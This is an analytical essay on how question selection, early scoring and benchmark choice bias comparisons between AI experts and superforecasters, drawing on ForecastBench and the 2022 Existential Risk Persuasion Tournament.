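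Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, used new methods to avoid such artefacts and found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions, but a lot when people had to give a range that they were fairly sure contained the right number. The bias varied by subject area but not by difficulty. Hand-picking seems to account for much of the overconfidence on the classic quizzes, but overconfidence also seems to be real in some other tasks. Researchers still disagree about its nature. In a recent adversarial collaboration, *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, two teams tried to eliminate the influence of particular tasks by using ones in which performance was ostensibly random.

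### Differential item functioning

Designers of school and university tests have a problem closer to the one in comparing AI experts with generalists. A question may favor one group of students for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. A difference in how often the groups answer it correctly doesn't prove this, because one group may simply know more. Test designers therefore check whether students of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly depending on their group, which is called differential item functioning.

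The usual procedure goes as follows:

1. Everyone answers the same questions, and the designers take each person's total score as a measure of ability.
2. They sort people into bands with similar totals. Within each band, they compare how often each group got a particular question right.
3. They combine the bands into one figure, often an odds ratio. If 60% of one group and 45% of the other get the question right, the odds are 1.5 and 0.82, and the ratio is about 1.8. A ratio near 1 gives no sign of a tilt.
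4. They remove the questions with large tilts from the total score, because these distort the measure of ability, and run the comparison again.
5. Reviewers read the flagged questions and decide whether the cause is relevant to the test. If a mathematics question is hard for one group because it uses the vocabulary of cricket, they will probably drop it.

Applying this method to forecasters would take far more people than most forecasting studies have. Test designers like to have a couple of hundred in each group, all answering the same questions. Brier scores could easily replace right and wrong answers, but unlike a school test, which has a fixed answer key, a forecasting question is scored on one outcome that might have gone the other way. As in the earlier 10%-and-30% example, that outcome determines which group the question seems to favor. Recruiting more forecasters won't average out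 this luck, because they all face the same outcome. Researchers would need many resolved questions of a given type before they could say that the type favors one group.

The method also fails if most of the questions favor the same group. Suppose the groups are equally able, but eight of ten questions give experts a 10-percentage-point higher chance of being right. The other two are fair, so the experts' average advantage is 8 points. Matching people by total score removes roughly that average, because a generalist must be more able than an expert to reach the same total. The eight biased questions will then seem to favor experts by only about 2 points, while the two fair ones will seem to favor generalists by about 8. Step 4 would remove the fair questions. If all ten questions favored experts equally, the procedure would flag none of them.

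In effect, it measures how far each question's gap is from the average gap *D*. It can't show whether *D* itself is biased, which is what matters when comparing experts with generalists.

Test designers can avoid this problem if they have some questions they already trust, or a separate measure of ability. Using geopolitical questions for this purpose could mislead researchers. If they matched people on geopolitical skill, they would treat any lead the experts still had on AI questions as a defect in those questions, when it might reflect the knowledge they wanted to measure.

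### Item response models

Item response models put the same ideas into an equation. A common version gives each person an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. The chance of a correct answer is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) adapted this approach to probability forecasts in *An IRT Forecasting Model* and fitted it to data from the Good Judgment Project. The model's skill estimates from the first three seasons predicted forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth season better than the earlier Brier scores did. Such a model is useful when people answer different questions, because it gives less credit for doing well on easy ones.

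The model doesn't correct for a tilt shared by all the questions. Its equation depends only on *θ* − *b*, the difference between ability and difficulty. If every expert's ability is raised by some amount, and every question is made harder for experts by the same amount, the predicted answers stay the same. The data therefore can't distinguish between experts who are better forecasters and experts who got questions that were all easier for them. To separate the two, researchers have to assume that at least a few questions are equally hard for both groups. The model also provides no information about questions that nobody asked.

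### No list of future events

The Konstanz researchers could sample fairly because they had a list of 65 cities, but there is no such list of the things AI might do by 2030. Researchers can draw at random from a bank of existing questions, but the sample will lack whatever the people who compiled the bank left out. Brenner and colleagues thought the population of questions was hard to define even for general knowledge, and it is harder to define for events that nobody has imagined yet.

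Unlike a quiz writer, someone who writes a forecasting question about next year cannot choose it because the answer is surprising, though the choice of topic and threshold can still favor one group. That safeguard disappears when someone assembles AI questions after the events.

The theory behind the city experiment also assumes that people have long experience of a fairly stable environment. German cities keep roughly the same order of size for decades, so the football cue keeps working. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that cues can fail when the environment changes. AI experts may know that a certain kind of benchmark is usually beaten within two years, and generalists may know that official forecasts usually predict adoption too early. Either pattern could stop holding.

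## Which questions get resolved first

The scored questions can lean towards certain answers even if nobody picks questions for their surprising answers, because some answers become known sooner than others. Questions with short deadlines favor people who expect little to change, while questions with long deadlines favor people who expect a lot to change if researchers score them before the deadlines arrive.

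### Short deadlines favor the status quo

Most events that people ask about do not happen within a few months. In the Metaculus bot tournament of spring 2026, about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Comparable figures for all questions on a major platform, or for AI questions alone, are hard to find. They would also depend on wording, since "Will the minister resign?" and "Will the minister stay?" get opposite answers from the same event. Market prices give a rough idea of how many questions are nearly settled, regardless of wording. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that half of the ForecastBench questions from forecasting sites had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

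Suppose an event has the same chance of happening each month and a 40% chance of happening within four years. The table compares a forecaster who always gives the exact probability with one who always says 0%. The last column shows how many independent questions are needed for the first forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

| Deadline | Chance of the event | Brier score, exact probability | Brier score, always 0% | Questions needed |
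|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.1% | 0.030 | 0.031 | about 490 |
| 1 year | 12% | 0.106 | 0.120 | about 120 |
| 4 years | 40% | 0.240 | 0.400 | 24 |

On three-month questions, a forecaster who knows the exact odds scores hardly better than one who thinks nothing will ever happen. A forecaster who says 10% on every question will on average score worse than one who says 0%, because 10% is the better forecast only if more than 5% of the events happen, and only 3.1% do. The forecaster who says 10% may still be exactly right about the chance of the event happening within four years, but expect it too soon.

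Superforecasters earned their title on IARPA questions that ran for a median of 82 days. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Good Judgment Open and similar sites rarely run questions for more than two years. Superforecasters beat thousands of other people on the same questions, so their success can't come just from answering "no". But a record on short questions is weak evidence of how well they judge changes that take several years.

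Individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a forecast of no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that changed slowly.

### Social scientists against simple models

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments outside AI that tested experts against simple models more directly. In the first, 86 teams of scientists predicted 12 monthly series for the United States from May 2020 to April 2021, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each main party, and several measures of racial and gender bias. Every team received the same 39 months of past data and could use any method. Six months later, after feedback and more data, 120 teams entered the second tournament.

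The organisers compared the scientists with three statistical models:

- the average of past values;
- a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn at random from past ones;
- a straight-line trend fitted to past data.

In the first tournament, the scientists were significantly more accurate than all three models on only one of the 12 series, a measure of how far people associate careers with men or women, and in the second they were on five. On political polarization in the second tournament, the straight-line trend had roughly half the scientists' error. The organisers also gave the first tournament's task to 802 members of the public, who did about as well as the scientists overall, though the scientists were better on four series.

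This seems fairly strong evidence that simple models are hard to beat over a year. The organisers chose the topics partly because earlier research suggested that a pandemic might affect them, which should have helped people with theories about what drives change. Even so, a model with no information about the pandemic usually did as well as they did.

The tournaments' average result is weaker evidence against expertise. Teams could forecast up to 12 series, including ones outside their field, and those with scientific expertise in the topic were more accurate. The old comparison with intelligence analysts has the same weakness, since they may also have been working outside their specialities. The tournaments also included no superforecasters. The series mostly measured attitudes and feelings, which tend to change gradually. AI adoption may behave somewhat like that, but benchmark scores have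 often jumped.

### Long deadlines, scored early

Each of those series produced a new figure every month, whatever its value. Many questions about AI have no such schedule. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, distinguish events with scheduled outcomes, such as next quarter's economic growth, from events that can happen at any time, such as wars and technological breakthroughs. A question like "Will X happen by 2030?" can resolve "yes" on any day but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline.

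Suppose 100 questions of this form all have a deadline four years away, and 40 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the four years. After one year, ten questions have resolved, all of them "yes". Suppose also that generalists gave every event a 30% chance and experts gave every event 60%. A positive *D* again means that the experts are ahead.

| Scored | Questions resolved | Resolved "yes" | Generalists | Experts | *D* |
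|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 10 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.16 | +0.33 |
| After 2 years | 20 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.16 | +0.33 |
| After 3 years | 30 | 30 | 0.49 | 0.16 | +0.33 |
| After the deadline | 100 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.03 |

The generalists are slightly more accurate over the full set, but for four years the experts appear much more accurate. Waiting from the first year to the third triples the number of resolved questions without correcting this, so the wrong answer looks better supported. A real set usually has a mixture of deadlines, so the bias would shrink as those deadlines pass.

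Rewording a question doesn't remove the bias, because the bias comes from when the event can happen. "Will AI fail to do X by 2030?" would resolve "no" early instead of "yes", but each group's errors would stay the same. Some questions can resolve early in either direction. Hoga and Lehmann give the example of whether a particular person will succeed a company's chief executive, which would resolve "no" early if someone else were appointed. For these questions, it is hard to say in advance which group early scoring would favor.

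Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 unscheduled events and an ideal forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. He checked the forecasts at ten dates. At the first nine, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. The forecasts matched how often the events happened only at the last date, when every deadline had passed.

He then looked for the same effect in Metaculus data from August 2024, covering 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Those 35 made up 1.7% of the set, but including them raised the frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for a given forecast.

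That shift was small because so few of the resolved questions had resolved before their deadlines, and Metaculus corrects for it in its public track record. The share of early resolutions could easily be much larger in a study with questions mainly about AI in 2030 and scores published in 2027.

Informal discussion of AI forecasts has the same problem. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gave an example of top forecasters underestimating AI. That summer, they had put only a 5% chance on AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. The example is fair, but if somebody had put 95% on a different breakthrough that never came, nobody could have called that forecast a failure until the year was over.

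### When forecasters expect early scoring

Early scoring can also change the forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann assume that people prefer a reward now to the same reward later. If an event happens early, forecasters who gave it a high probability collect their reward early, and if it doesn't, everyone waits. This gives forecasters a reason to report a higher probability than they believe.

For a forecaster rewarded by Brier score, with one early date and one late date, the best report is

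*G* = (*p* + *kr*) / (1 + *kr*)

where *p* is the true chance that the event happens at all, *k* is the chance that it happens early, and *r* is how much more an early reward is worth than a late one. Take an event with a 40% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early. A person who values an early reward at twice a late one has *r* = 1 and should report (0.4 + 0.2)/1.2 = 50%. With *r* = 0, the formula gives the honest 40%.

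Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* describes a scoring rule that has a similar effect even on people who are happy to wait. The rule multiplies a forecaster's score by the share of the time the question was open that they took part. If a 100-day question resolves after ten days, someone who forecast on those ten days gets credit for full participation instead of 10%, so forecasters gain by starting with a high probability and lowering it later.

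Researchers can't correct this bias by dropping questions afterwards, because the recorded forecasts are already too high. The bias may not affect comparisons between experts and generalists much, since both groups face the same rules. It would matter if one group cared more about quick rewards, for instance because its members compete for prizes while the other group answers a survey as a favour.

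### Records can only rise

Many AI questions are about records, such as the highest score any system has reached on a test or the most anyone has spent on training a system. These records can only rise or stay the same. If someone predicts that the highest score at the end of 2030 will be 60%, a score of 61% in 2027 would show that the forecast was too low, but a forecast of 95% can't be shown to be too high until the end of 2030.

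The 2022 tournament (XPT) asked how much the computing for the most expensive AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $65 million among experts. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these forecasts with Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for the largest training run in 2023. The superforecasters' median was therefore already too low a year before the deadline. If the experts' median was too high, nobody could have confirmed that until the end of 2024.

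Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and expected much faster progress than most of the others, discussed the 2030 part of the question in his 2023 post *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants sceptical of AI risk expected a cost of $100 million in 2030, while worried participants expected $156 million. McCluskey's median was $300 million for 2024 and $12 billion for 2030. He had seen an estimate of up to $150 million for an upcoming model from Anthropic, and wrote that when the sceptics would "be proven wrong" depended mainly on how long a clear report on spending would take.

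McCluskey treated the result as settled seven years before the deadline, which makes sense because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong early. His own forecast of $12 billion can't be proved too high until 2030. The question also did little to distinguish between the two camps. A cost of $150 million would mean the worried camp was closer, but a cost in the billions would mean both were far too low. He thought the question was too far from the main disagreement to change many people's minds about catastrophe.

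The institute could score the tournament's question about the Mathematical Olympiad because AI reached gold-medal level in 2025. If AI had still been falling short, the question would have stayed open, and a group that had expected a medal much later would not yet have received any credit. This bias probably did not create the experts' lead on AI benchmarks. They also led on the other three benchmarks, where they assigned an average probability of about 30% to the actual outcomes, compared with about 12% for the superforecasters.

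### Waiting for the deadline

Lehmann proposes scoring a question only after its deadline has passed, even if the answer came years earlier. Researchers would group questions by deadline and score each group together, so that events that didn't happen count alongside those that did. In the example with 100 questions, this gives the correct *D* of −0.03, but researchers must wait three more years to use the ten answers from the first year.

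Long-range forecasts can take impractically long to check. Lehmann argues that until 2038, nobody can properly check the US Geological Survey's 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, published in 2008, without adding assumptions. Similarly, a government deciding in 2027 whose AI forecasts for 2030 to believe would not learn who was right until after it had made its decision.

He prefers to ask for a probability for each year from the start. Researchers could then score the first year on all 100 events, the 10 that happened that year and the 90 that did not. If both groups in the example had spread their probabilities evenly over the four years, generalists would have given 7.5% for the first year and experts 15%. The generalists' forecast is closer to the actual rate of 10%, so they score better, as they do over the full four years.

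Their lead is only about 0.002. By the standard used in the table of deadlines, detecting it would take around 2,300 independent questions, compared with about 380 if researchers waited for the four-year results. Even when done properly, early scoring covers a short period, for which both groups give low probabilities and nearly agree.

For existing forecasts, Lehmann suggests that researchers might fill in the missing yearly figures by assuming, for instance, that the risk is the same each year. This seems reasonable for earthquakes but doubtful for AI. An expert who gives 60% by 2030 may expect progress to speed up and put most of that chance in the last year. Assuming a constant risk would then penalise the expert for a first-year forecast they never made.

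### The argument over ForecastBench

The dispute over ForecastBench shows how heavily a comparison can depend on which questions have resolved, although this one is between AI systems and superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead by a modest margin. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models placed above the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking, which covers only the software-generated "dataset" questions. By mid-April, three of the four had fallen back as more questions resolved.

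In April's main ranking, superforecasters led on both types of question. Their lead was larger on the "market" questions from forecasting sites, where they scored 80.3 and the best AI system scored 75.8. On this scale, always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Good Judgment complains in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, and that these leaned towards the shortest periods and towards dataset questions. It adds in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the longer-range questions, which need more judgment, were still pending.

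Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the complaint is partly right. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, Dominus counts 57 as resolved. The other 33 were still open two years later. The excess of dataset questions is less of a problem because the overall ranking gives the two types equal weight, even though superforecasters had 521 resolved dataset questions.

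By August, the best AI system had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, scoring 76.6 to their 75.6. The superforecasters' score had dropped 4.7 points since April, even though their forecasts were two years old. Dominus attributes the drop to the scale, which depends on the difficulty of all resolved market questions. The published score fell as harder questions were added.

In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputed the label. It describes two market questions as dataset questions "in market clothing": whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. If these examples are typical, a lead on market questions is weaker evidence of judgment about unusual events than the label suggests.

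Dominus checked whether the number of near-certain questions the superforecasters got had put them at a disadvantage. Their average Brier score on market questions was 0.0173 better than the market's. Adjusting their mix of certain and uncertain questions to match the whole pool raised that lead only to 0.0179, so this part of the selection made almost no difference. The adjustment can't show how they would have scored on the 33 questions without answers.

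## A tournament that mixed AI with other risks

Several of the earlier examples come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organisers put AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological threats into a single set of questions. Experts were more accurate on the four AI questions with public detailed results, while superforecasters were more accurate on two about climate technology. The groups tied across all the resolved questions.

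### Participants and format

Philip Tetlock's research team ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Some Forecasting Research Institute posts swap these two numbers.) The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

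In the results, a "domain expert" is someone answering a question in their own field. An AI researcher is a domain expert on questions about benchmark scores but not on questions about the price of hydrogen.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members argued and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For more distant dates, they tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

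The discussion seems not to have spoiled the comparison by bringing the groups' forecasts together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

The experts were an unusual sample. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The organisers warned that the people who signed up could not be assumed to represent experts in their fields.

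### Who chose the questions

Before anyone joined, the organisers had chosen four subjects (AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war) and three time horizons (under three years, ten years, and 30 years or more), and had published sample questions.

Their aims are clearest in the paper that Karger and colleagues wrote shortly before the tournament. They thought forecasting tournaments could help by tracking short-run events that anyone could verify and that might be precursors of a catastrophe, but only if the events really were precursors. This criterion makes sense for an early-warning system, but it leaves out much of what people want to know about AI. For example, a finance ministry might want to know how many accountants use AI, but that number is unlikely to be a useful warning sign of human extinction.

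*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59 questions in the tournament, while the institute counts 172. The institute probably counts each deadline separately, since 59 questions with three deadlines each would make 177. If so, the 38 resolved questions are mostly the short-range versions of questions that the organisers also asked about 2030 and later. They may cover much of the tournament's subject matter, but only its first two or three years.

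The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results does not give the number of AI questions among the 38 that resolved. It lists bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons, AI benchmarks and "other AI progress indicators", without a count for each. It gives figures for four AI questions, and the question about the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 is presumably another. AI therefore makes up at least a tenth of the resolved questions and possibly a good deal more, so its influence on the overall result is uncertain.

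Some of the AI questions bundled several conditions together. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts of AI timelines with the institute, quotes one that asked when a single "advanced AI" system would meet four criteria:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out;
- answer questions well across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews;
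- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The system also had to be publicly known and tested. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 and AI experts gave 2046. The question could stay open even if a system were far more capable than either group imagined, because nobody had taught it to play an Atari game.

### A tie over 38 questions

Superforecasters and domain experts had almost identical accuracy on the resolved questions. The institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

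The questions were hard enough and predictable enough to reveal large differences in accuracy. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which puts them at about the third percentile. That gap is ten times as large as the one between the tournament's own groups. There was no large difference between superforecasters and experts, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

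Mixing subjects probably made the tie more reliable as a result for the whole set of questions. A surprise in language models has little to do with the price of hydrogen, so 38 questions spread over several fields provide more independent evidence than 38 questions about AI would. But the result is an average over those fields, and few people deciding whose AI forecasts to trust care about that average.

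Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical individual, more than five times the largest gap between groups. This complicates any comparison of group medians, because the groups differed greatly in size once people had chosen which questions to answer. By Hadshar's figures, about 30 superforecasters and between five and nine AI experts answered the questions about AI timelines. One unusual answer can shift the median of five forecasts much more than the median of 30.

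### Why predicting no change did so well

Individual forecasters failed to beat either a forecast of no change or one that continued the current trend. The institute found weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that they beat the trend forecast.

The organisers put this down partly to the number of questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. A tournament about catastrophes is bound to include many questions about unlikely events. The organisers wanted to know about early signs of disaster, and most such signs don't appear within two or three years.

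Cautious forecasters score well on these questions, but their scores barely differ from one another. If one group gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by 0.0008. On the question about the Mathematical Olympiad, the scores differed by 0.12, about 150 times as much. The institute reported its results in standard deviations, and if it standardised each question separately, the questions about unlikely events would count for more than these raw differences suggest. Even so, a set of questions with mostly near-certain outcomes tends to produce ties.

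The success of the no-change forecast is therefore weak evidence about AI. Benchmark scores rose further than either group expected, so the forecast almost certainly did not do well on them, and its good average must have come from other subjects. Trend extrapolation may have been more accurate on the benchmarks. Using the overall result to predict that AI will stay as it is would mean applying a pattern from nuclear weapons and carbon capture to a field where it did not hold.

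### Four questions about AI

The institute reports the probability that each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages. The fourth test is winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
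|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts always gave the outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but never as much as 50%, so it still surprised them.

A benchmark score can take many values, so the first three rows presumably give the probability of reaching the actual score or a higher one. By that measure, a group that wildly overestimated AI would look best. If a system scored 70% and a group had been sure that it would score at least 90%, that group would have given the outcome a probability of 100%. But both groups here gave the outcome a probability below 50% on every test, so both underestimated AI, and the experts' higher figures reflect forecasts that were closer to the results.

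The experts did better on these four questions, but it would be easy to make too much of this. As noted earlier, all four outcomes may reflect a single surprise. The percentages may also come from very few AI experts, if as few answered these questions as answered the ones about timelines. The superforecasters' median was also too low on the question about training costs, but that is hardly an independent surprise.

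### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50, so the superforecasters' error was a quarter smaller.

Both groups did much worse on direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, or 32 and 60 times the actual figure. The superforecasters were closer, but their error was still too large to suggest good judgment.

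The superforecasters were closer on climate and the experts were closer on AI, but there is no good way to compare the size of their leads from these numbers. For AI, the institute published the probabilities forecasters gave to the outcomes, but for climate it published median forecasts, which are on a different scale.

### Did the experts simply expect more change?

The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on all six questions. AI then moved faster than either group expected, and climate technology moved more slowly. By the break-even rule described earlier, that alone would make the experts look better on AI and the superforecasters look better on climate, even if neither group knew more than the other. Shifting all of the superforecasters' forecasts towards faster change would have produced the same wins and losses.

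Hadshar's post fits this reading. She notes that experts and superforecasters disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, that the experts' estimates were usually higher, and that they disagreed most about AI. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

One objection is that AI specialists supplied the expert forecasts of benchmarks and climate specialists supplied those of hydrogen costs, so no single group leaned towards change in both fields. Perhaps experts in any technical field tend to overestimate how fast it will change, and AI changed fast enough to make them look good. Or perhaps the tournament attracted experts who expect a dramatic future whatever their speciality, which would not be surprising given how it advertised for them.

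The AI timeline forecasts offer some evidence for the second explanation. Hadshar gives the AI specialists' answers and also the medians for all the experts who answered, including those from other fields.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |

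Experts in other fields did not resemble the superforecasters, or pull the combined expert median towards theirs, on the date of advanced AI or on Bostrom's view by 2050. They should have done both if knowledge of AI were the only reason for expecting it early. The AI specialists stood out only on the shortest horizon. This evidence isn't decisive, because some of the other experts studied existential risk in general and may have known a lot about AI.

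Another comparison suggests that the AI experts' lean may be partly due to which experts happened to answer. The tournament asked whether world output would, in any year up to 2100, be more than 15% above its previous peak, which would be growth far beyond anything in modern history. The five AI experts who answered gave a median probability of 25%. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts answered the same question, and their median was 5%. The superforecasters' median was about 3% both times. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and people may have given it less thought. But it took place between November 2022 and February 2023, around the release of ChatGPT, which one might have expected to raise the experts' median.

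The superforecasters also leaned towards change on climate technology, though less than the experts did. They expected direct air capture to reach 32 times the level it did, so they weren't simply betting on the status quo.

AI questions on which progress disappointed would help separate knowledge of AI from a general expectation of change. If the AI experts had predicted the disappointments as well as the breakthroughs, that would be strong evidence that they understood the subject better. If they had overestimated progress on those questions, their success on the benchmarks would look more like luck that their field changed quickly. None of the four published AI results is a disappointment, so we can't use them to tell knowledge from a general expectation of change. The institute also picked out the six questions to describe what had surprised forecasters, and the remaining 32 might show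 a different pattern. It seems quite likely to me that the experts' general expectation of change explains part of their success, but six questions aren't enough to show that it explains all of it.

### How far the result reaches

The tie is reasonably good evidence of how the two groups compare on short-range questions about threats to humanity, mixed in roughly the proportions the organisers chose. If the organisers had asked twice as many questions about AI benchmarks and half as many about climate technology and weapons, the experts might well have won. If each question counted equally, a tie overall and an expert lead on the four AI benchmarks also imply that the superforecasters were slightly ahead on the other questions taken together.

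The study provides thin evidence that experts forecast AI benchmarks better than generalists. This gives some reason to ask AI researchers first for a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, and to expect even their forecasts to be too low if progress continues to surprise people as it did after 2022.

The tournament doesn't support a conclusion about AI in general, because none of the published AI results concerns how widely people use AI or how it affects jobs and output.

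The study also does not show whom to believe about extinction. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. It concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term assessments are more credible. This may be partly because the groups did not disagree on many of the short-run questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

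The questions due to resolve in 2030 will cover more of the economy, including American spending on computer research and development. Some of them can't separate the groups. For example, both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then. The question of whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists could separate them, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the outcome. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so the experts will do better by about 0.15 on the Brier score if he affirms it, and the superforecasters will do better by 0.008 if he doesn't. The experts' 9% is the median of five people's forecasts.

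## Contests written by AI researchers and safety groups

All four of the tournament's published AI results concern how well systems perform on tests, and other AI forecasting contests have a similar emphasis. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley who worries about AI safety, started a contest made up mostly of benchmark questions. Benchmark questions also made up about half of a survey on AI progress in 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. AI Digest wrote the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and becomes dangerous. If people with one outlook choose all the questions, forecasters who share that outlook may look more accurate than they are.

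Neither contest put AI experts and generalists on an equal footing, so both are better evidence about how people choose questions than about who forecasts well.

### Why benchmarks dominate

Benchmark scores are public, and developers update them often. A question such as "What will be the best score on MATH on June 30, 2023?" needs little explanation, and forecasters can look up past scores and extend the trend. Sarma and colleagues call public benchmarks the main tool for tracking AI progress, although they think benchmarks are failing at this.

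People who start from what they want to know tend to write questions that are harder to use. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for several of these projects, commissioned a list published as *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023). Many entries are ordinary forecasting questions. Others have the same form but can't be resolved, and some are closer to research projects or suggestions for gathering data. Someone who needs a dozen questions with answers by next December will probably leave out most entries of the last two kinds.

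The AI Digest survey also included other measures, but they were hard to score. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that the revenue question covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because it is hard to separate AI revenue from other revenue at a company like Google or Microsoft. After xAI bought the social network X, the organisers had to estimate how much of the combined revenue came from AI. Another question asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025 and dropped one of the four, persuasion, so nobody could score that part.

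### Selection among benchmarks

The benchmarks people ask about are not a random sample. Researchers usually build a new benchmark because models have begun to pass the old ones, and they make it hard enough that current models fail. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when Steinhardt's contest began, and at least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was far too hard for models. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, started at about 2% in late 2024.

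Forecasts can differ widely on a new test, where one forecaster might expect a score of 15% next year and another 60%. They can differ by only a few points on an old test where every leading model scores in the high 80s. Question writers therefore have good reason to prefer new tests. But scores on a new test often rise steeply at first and then more slowly, so a set of new tests will tend to favor forecasters who expect fast progress. A mixture of old and new tests is needed to show whether those forecasters also foresee the slowdown.

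Developers also work hardest on the tests that people watch. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, first in its announcements, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test in training. Scores can therefore rise faster than the underlying ability. Knowing which tests the laboratories care about gives an AI expert an advantage in predicting scores, but may be of little help in predicting how useful AI will be.

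A score also counts only if it is published by the time the question closes. Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google published the result on June 30, 2022, the day Steinhardt's first questions closed. His forecasters had predicted 12.7%, which was nearly 38 points too low. If Google had published a day later, their forecast would have been about 6 points too high.

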